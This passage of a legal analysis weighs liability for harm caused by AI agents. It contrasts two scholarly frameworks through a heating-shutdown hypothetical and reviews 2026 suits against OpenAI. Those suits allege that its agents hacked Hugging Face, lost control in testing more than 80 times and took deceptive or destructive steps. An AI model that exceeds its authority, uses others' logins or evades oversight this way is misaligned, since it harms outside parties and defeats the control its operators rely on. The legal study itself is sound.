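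Control matters most in the heating case. The manager set the goal and the agent chose how to reach it, which Yao compares to hiring an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. The manager had also authorised a search for invoices but not a shutdown, which favours her as well. Reliance matters little here because she did not act on the agent's advice. It would matter in a case like *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Foreseeability helps to show that the businesses owed a duty, but it is little help in dividing liability between them. The shutdown was still a means to the manager's goal, so it was not a frolic.

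Yao would therefore hold the developer or deployer liable for letting the agent take such a step without confirmation. If the agent had gone on a frolic, acting outside its assigned task, the user would owe nothing and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. Ramakrishnan applies the same doctrine but thinks neither the developer nor the user would be vicariously liable for an unrelated fraud.

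The contractor analogy is incomplete because a victim can sue a human contractor but not an AI agent. The analogy is a reason to excuse the manager, but it is not a reason to make the developer pay in the agent's place. Yao relies on product liability for that, although American courts usually judge design defects by a test close to negligence.

### Where the two frameworks disagree

| Variation on the heating case | Herbosch | Yao |
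|---|---|---|
| The original case | The AI company pays without proof of fault; the firm and the manager pay according to what they could judge | The firm or the AI company pays for allowing the step without confirmation; the manager probably doesn't |
| The firm removed the AI company's confirmation step | The AI company is still liable to the clinic, but the firm bears a larger share | Mainly the firm pays |
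| The manager turned off confirmations after a clear warning | Her share rises because she understood the risk | Her share may rise, but the design may still be defective if it let the agent harm neighbours without a further check |
| The agent defrauds a stranger for no reason connected with heating | The stranger is an outsider, so the result is much the same as in the original case | The manager pays nothing, and the AI company is strictly liable |
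| The agent's log is missing | The claim against the AI company changes little | The court may draw conclusions against whoever controlled the log |

Both frameworks would protect the manager in the original case. They differ mainly on whether an AI company should be liable if it took reasonable care and supplied a good safeguard. Herbosch would still make the company pay, because the patient could do nothing to protect herself. Yao would keep fault-based liability where the log shows what happened, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where that evidence is truly unavailable.

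Yao's framework is easier for a court to use now, because a jury could consider all five variables when it assigns percentages of fault. But nobody has tested it against real verdicts, and it relies on logs that the defendants usually control. Herbosch's rule for outsiders would require legislation, or a court willing to impose strict liability on developers.

A legislature could combine the two. If outsiders could recover from the developer without proving fault, the patient would not have to reconstruct from the log what the agent did over the weekend. The developer could then use the log to seek contribution from the software firm and the manager, who can better afford to litigate that question than the patient can.

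## Losses negligence law does not cover, and the first lawsuits over agents

The clinic may never recover its week of lost income, however a court divides the fault. Negligence law covers physical injury and property damage from almost any careless act that foreseeably risks causing them, but it covers purely financial loss, and distress without physical injury, only in a few kinds of case.

Financial loss can spread much further than physical harm. When part of the wall of a Manhattan office tower collapsed in 1997, the falling bricks endangered only people nearby, but the city closed the surrounding streets and many businesses lost customers. New York's highest court rejected claims for the lost income in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001). It reasoned that allowing claims only for personal injury or property damage was a principled way to limit liability. In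 *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), where a lender had relied on carelessly audited accounts, Judge Cardozo similarly feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

Businesses can also insure against interruptions or deal with them in contracts, whereas a pedestrian cannot bargain with a driver before being hit.

### Sorting the clinic's losses

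In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a metal factory. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It refused another £1,767 for the profit on four further batches that the factory could not melt while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to the factory's property. American courts generally make the same distinction.

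Suppose the clinic's spoiled medicine cost $40,000 and would have earned $10,000 in profit, and the clinic lost another $60,000 in income because the building was cold.

| Loss | Kind of loss | Recoverable in negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| The spoiled medicine ($40,000) | Property damage | Yes |
| Profit the clinic would have made on that medicine ($10,000) | Financial loss that follows from property damage | Usually |
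| Income lost because the building was cold ($60,000) | Pure economic loss | Usually not |
| The patient's illness, and her distress about it | Bodily injury and its consequences | Yes |
| The distress of her husband, who hears about it by telephone | Emotional harm alone | Usually not |
| The distress of another patient, who wrongly fears that his dose was spoiled | Emotional harm alone | Usually not |

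The clinic could therefore prove $110,000 of losses and recover $50,000.

The clinic would have a better argument for recovering the rest of its losses in California. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor took too long to renovate the heating and air conditioning at a county airport, and a restaurant there lost business. California's highest court let the restaurant sue, although it had no contract with the contractor and had suffered no property damage. The clinic's argument would still be weaker than the restaurant's, because the county had hired the contractor partly for the restaurant's benefit. The manager gave the agent its task to lower her own bill, and nobody meant the work to benefit the clinic.

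The same court read the exception narrowly in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Gas escaped from a storage site for months, thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost their customers. The businesses could not recover because the gas company had not been acting on their behalf. The clinic's position is closer to that of these businesses than to the restaurant's.

The clinic may do better with a contract claim against its landlord. If the lease entitles it to heat, it can sue for the lost income without proving that anyone was careless, although the lease may cap the damages. It could not bring that claim against the AI company.

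The law also limits who can recover for distress. The patient can recover for her own distress because it follows from her illness, but her husband would have to satisfy a special rule for relatives. In California, under *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), he must have been present when the injury happened and aware that it was happening. Other states have their own versions, and some allow a claim by a person who was nearly hurt himself, which would not help someone at the other end of a telephone line.

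### Computer access that damages nothing

An intrusion into a computer system often causes losses outside the protected categories. For example, the files may be intact, but the owner has to pay specialists to confirm this, and its staff lose days of work.

*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) shows how little tort law may offer such an owner. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails over almost two years to as many as 35,000 of the company's employees, criticising how it treated its staff. Intel told him to stop and tried to block the messages, but he got round its efforts. The company sued him for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property. California's highest court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. The time employees spent reading them was not an injury to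 the computers, the court held.

This is a serious obstacle for the victim in Ramakrishnan's example of a model that repeatedly enters a database and changes nothing. The victim can distinguish *Hamidi*, because Hamidi never broke into anything and used an email system that accepted messages from outside. Yet the court based its decision on the lack of damage, and an intruder that sends few requests may cause none. An agent that sends many requests might impair the system, which *Hamidi* leaves open as a ground for liability. The National Law Review (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents launched more than 16,500 scans at a United Nations website. If the scans had slowed the site for other visitors, its owner could argue that this was impairment.

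Legislatures have filled part of this gap. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act lets a computer's owner recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. But the Act requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, and a company whose agent broke in during a malfunction will argue that nobody there knew about the break-in.

### A duty to guard against serious wrongs by agents

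Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care so that developers must take reasonable care not to release an agent that causes financial or emotional harm by behaving in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Courts would use intentional torts and criminal law to identify which wrongs count. No court has adopted this duty.

The proposal matters most where a business replaces a person with software. A customer defrauded by a human salesman can normally recover from his employer, even if the employer supervised him well. A customer who loses money to an AI sales agent's lies may have no claim, because her loss is purely financial. Under the proposed duty she could sue the developer, but unlike the first customer, she would have to prove that the defendant's carelessness caused her loss.

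The duty is separate from Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, which would help a claimant prove carelessness. Without the duty, a judge would dismiss the defrauded customer's claim no matter how careless the developer was.

One ground for the duty is developers' public promises. Leading companies publish rules for their models' behaviour and assure the public that they test for dangerous conduct. American courts sometimes hold that someone who takes on a protective task must perform it carefully. But that rule mostly concerns physical harm, and it usually applies only if somebody relied on the promise or the careless work increased the danger. A duty based only on promises would also give developers a reason to promise less.

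The public's dependence on developers is a stronger reason to impose a duty on them. Ramakrishnan observes that society relies heavily on developers to discover, understand and reduce the risks of their models. Someone defrauded by an AI agent could not have inspected the model and usually could not have known which model it was. Such dependence is a familiar reason for imposing duties on people such as doctors and trustees, though patients and beneficiaries, unlike the fraud victim, have a relationship with the people they depend on.

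The developer also made the agent. The law does not normally require one person to stop another from doing wrong, but it can require this of parents, employers and others with some control over the wrongdoer. A developer shapes its model's conduct more thoroughly than an employer shapes a worker's, because the worker is also shaped by an upbringing and a private life that the employer did not choose. It would therefore be odd to require care from employers but not from developers.

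*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) is the best precedent. An employee of PJT, an investment bank, used a fake investment to defraud a charity and another investor of about $25 million. The victims alleged that the bank had kept him on and failed to supervise him despite signs of dishonesty. New York's highest court let the claim go ahead, although the loss was purely financial. An employer can therefore owe outsiders a duty to guard against an employee's fraud. The clinic's lawyers would argue that an AI company owes the same duty when it knows, or should know, that its model tends to use other people's logins.

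The comparison is limited because the court decided only whether the claim could proceed, and because the claimants pointed to warning signs about one man. A developer will usually have only general evidence about its model, such as the share of tests in which the model exceeded its authority, although that evidence applies to every copy.

#### The fear of unlimited liability

Any court asked to adopt the duty would hear Cardozo's objection. Suppose an agent breaks into a payment company's system and stops card payments for a day, and 100,000 shops lose $500 each. One malfunction has caused $50 million in financial losses, and the same model may be working for thousands of other customers.

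The requirement of serious wrongdoing excludes many claims. An agent would not trigger the duty by making an unauthorised offer to a customer or carelessly giving bad financial advice. But the requirement does not limit how many people can sue over one serious wrong, such as the computer crime that caused all 100,000 shops to lose money.

A court could add a second limit and allow claims only by people whose own money, accounts or rights the agent interfered with. The law of deceit works roughly this way, since a liar is generally liable to the people he meant or expected to rely on the lie. Under this limit, the payment company could sue but the shops could not. The defrauded customer could still sue, and her loss could not exceed what the agent took from her and the direct consequences of the taking.

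That second limit answers most of the objection, but it may exclude the clinic. The agent's probable crime was against the owner of the building's control system. The clinic lost its heat only as a result of that crime, so its $60,000 of lost income resembles the shops' losses. The clinic would have a stronger claim if its lease gave it a right to use the equipment. If the agent had used its own access to shut down the plant recklessly but lawfully, the proposed duty would not apply, even though the clinic would have lost its heat in the same way.

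The duty would seldom help people whose only harm is emotional distress. The law of intentional torts compensates deliberately inflicted distress only when the conduct is extreme and outrageous. An agent that threatened to reveal a stranger's medical records unless he paid might well meet that test, but one that published a rude article about him probably would not.

### The nonprofit's suit over Hugging Face

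The first suits over AI agents mostly avoid these limits by relying on statutes and public nuisance, which do not require a claimant to show the kind of harm that negligence law protects against. But these claims offer little or no compensation to the people the agents harmed.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026, over an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-access law, took or used data without permission, and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

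Only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue for damages under that Act, and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, as Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* notes. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge a business practice for breaking another law. LASST also claims that OpenAI acted unfairly by leaving others to bear the cost of its unsafe decisions.

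LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the order would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation and from unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the order would make the whole industry change how it develops models. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the Hugging Face hack "a serious incident" but said the suit was "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

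LASST first has to show that it is entitled to sue. Since 2004, private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association spent staff time helping members deal with an insurer's policy. But the spending must be separate from the cost of preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI may also argue that educating regulators about dangerous AI is LASST's normal work.

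LASST must then prove knowledge. Lotz reports the allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST points to the company's decisions to switch off its agents' cyber safeguards and to give them tasks they could not solve as intended. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST also alleges OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. Evidence only that staff had missed the signs would show carelessness, which is enough for negligence but not for this Act.

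LASST also alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems. If a court accepted this claim and treated the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's, it would partly settle the dispute among scholars over whether a model can have a legally relevant state of mind. The ruling could help the owner of any system that an agent enters with someone else's login.

Bot Mutiny quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI is responsible because it is "both the developer and deployer" of the AI. California's bar on the autonomous-AI defence gives LASST only limited help. The statute removes one defence, but it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. It also refers to AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

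Finally, courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI has pointed to its published technical report, its slower development and a model it held back. OpenAI may argue that these steps leave nothing for an injunction to prevent. No ruling in the case had come to light by December 2026.

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General brought the case in the public interest, under the common law and the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. They concern harm that ChatGPT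 allegedly caused to its users and to people its users hurt. Florida seeks damages, an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The case came to involve agents on September 28, when the state asked for a temporary injunction. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked into outside servers and government websites. The state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. The state also wants to keep ChatGPT away from minors, stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe, and prohibit it from using first-person language.

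The state argues that it needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, because the trade practices law expressly allows injunctions. A private claimant would normally also have to show that waiting for trial would cause irreparable harm. Even if the state is right, its evidence poorly supports its request. The agents broke into other people's systems during tests, and no customer in Florida was using them. If a court found ChatGPT's advertising deceptive, it could easily order OpenAI to change the advertising, but that finding would be a weak reason to stop research on new models in San Francisco. OpenAI could also object that one state may not control what a company does in another.

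The incidents are more relevant to whether OpenAI told the truth about safety. The motion uses quotes from OpenAI's leaders as evidence against the company, and WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admits selling a service "without fully knowing how it works". Every developer of such models does the same, so this can show deception only if OpenAI led customers to believe otherwise.

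According to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. It also said it was willing to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry. The pause weakens the case for an urgent order, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI can end it at any time.

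A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and no decision on the injunction had been reported by December 2026. Texas has since brought its own suit over ChatGPT under its consumer-protection law (The Post Newspaper, 2026, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

### California's suit over testing

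California's suit, filed on November 16, 2026, is the most directly about agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and misled people about this. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

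The state describes the risk sensibly. It names a specific danger that OpenAI allegedly knew about, rather than warning generally that AI may be dangerous. It also names precautions the company could have taken, such as a sounder test environment and closer supervision.

California says OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents it was testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. So the number may rise, or many of the incidents may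 turn out to be minor.

#### Unfair competition

Unlike LASST, the attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. The state bases its case on the intrusions and on allegedly misleading statements about how safely OpenAI develops and tests its models. It seeks court orders, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. KPBS also mentions damages, but the complaint's title lists only penalties and equitable relief, and equitable relief does not include compensation for victims such as Hugging Face.

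The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But in a 1973 case about the deceptive sale of encyclopedias, California's highest court counted one violation for each person who heard the misleading claims. If a court counted the same way and a million Californians had read a misleading statement by OpenAI, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The penalty may therefore depend far more on the statements than on the hacking.

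#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something that a whole community or a considerable number of people are entitled to enjoy. Traditional examples include blocked roads and polluted rivers. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance claims extend. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a judgment against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was poisonous. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The court held that public nuisance does not cover the manufacture, marketing and sale of lawful products, partly because such liability would have no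 clear limit.

OpenAI's position is worse than Johnson & Johnson's in one respect, because it was running the agents itself and had not sold them. Defendants in nuisance cases are often businesses that let something harmful escape from their premises. But the state also has to show a substantial interference with the public, and 80 separate incidents at particular websites and companies may not be enough. The state's most alarming examples, attacks on power grids and hospitals, are possible future harms. If a court accepts a risk of future harm as the nuisance, it will have to decide how likely that harm is, using the same poor evidence that makes Hand's formula hard to apply to catastrophes.

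#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says the suit seems to single it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. It also says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

The first reply may persuade the public more than it would a judge. Since *The T.J. Hooper*, courts have been willing to find a whole industry careless, and a reasonable laboratory would have foreseen a problem that every laboratory has identified. The reply is more useful against the nuisance claim, where the court must weigh the value of the testing. If nobody can yet test dangerous capabilities without some escapes, stopping the tests could leave the public worse off. But OpenAI would still have to explain why closer monitoring would not have been enough.

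IBTimes UK described the case as still at the stage of allegations on November 17, and no ruling had come to light by December.

### What the suits could mean for released models

The attack on Hugging Face and the 80 losses of control all happened in testing. California alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. OpenAI could use that allegation against the clinic, because it suggests that customers receive a safer version.

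The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI is well aware that its models are unpredictable and often take destructive or deceptive steps to complete their tasks. If the state can prove this, it would help the clinic. A person injured by a released model could also use the state's supporting documents, if they became public, to show what the company knew. She would still have to show that the version that injured her still had this tendency despite its safeguards.

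The testing cases are also simpler than the heating case because OpenAI trained the models, set the tasks and ran the agents. It cannot blame a deployer who removed a safeguard or a user who gave an agent her mailbox. A judgment against OpenAI would not decide how to divide fault among several businesses or whether a model is a product.

Florida's suit concerns a released product and includes negligence and strict liability claims. A ruling on those claims could affect all chatbot developers. But because the alleged harm came from conversations, the ruling would leave open most of the questions about an agent that acts on its own after a harmless instruction.

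Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). A company that has publicly identified the risk of liability claims over AI agents will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have expected an agent to cause harm. The warning is not an admission that Anthropic would be liable for anything its agents do.
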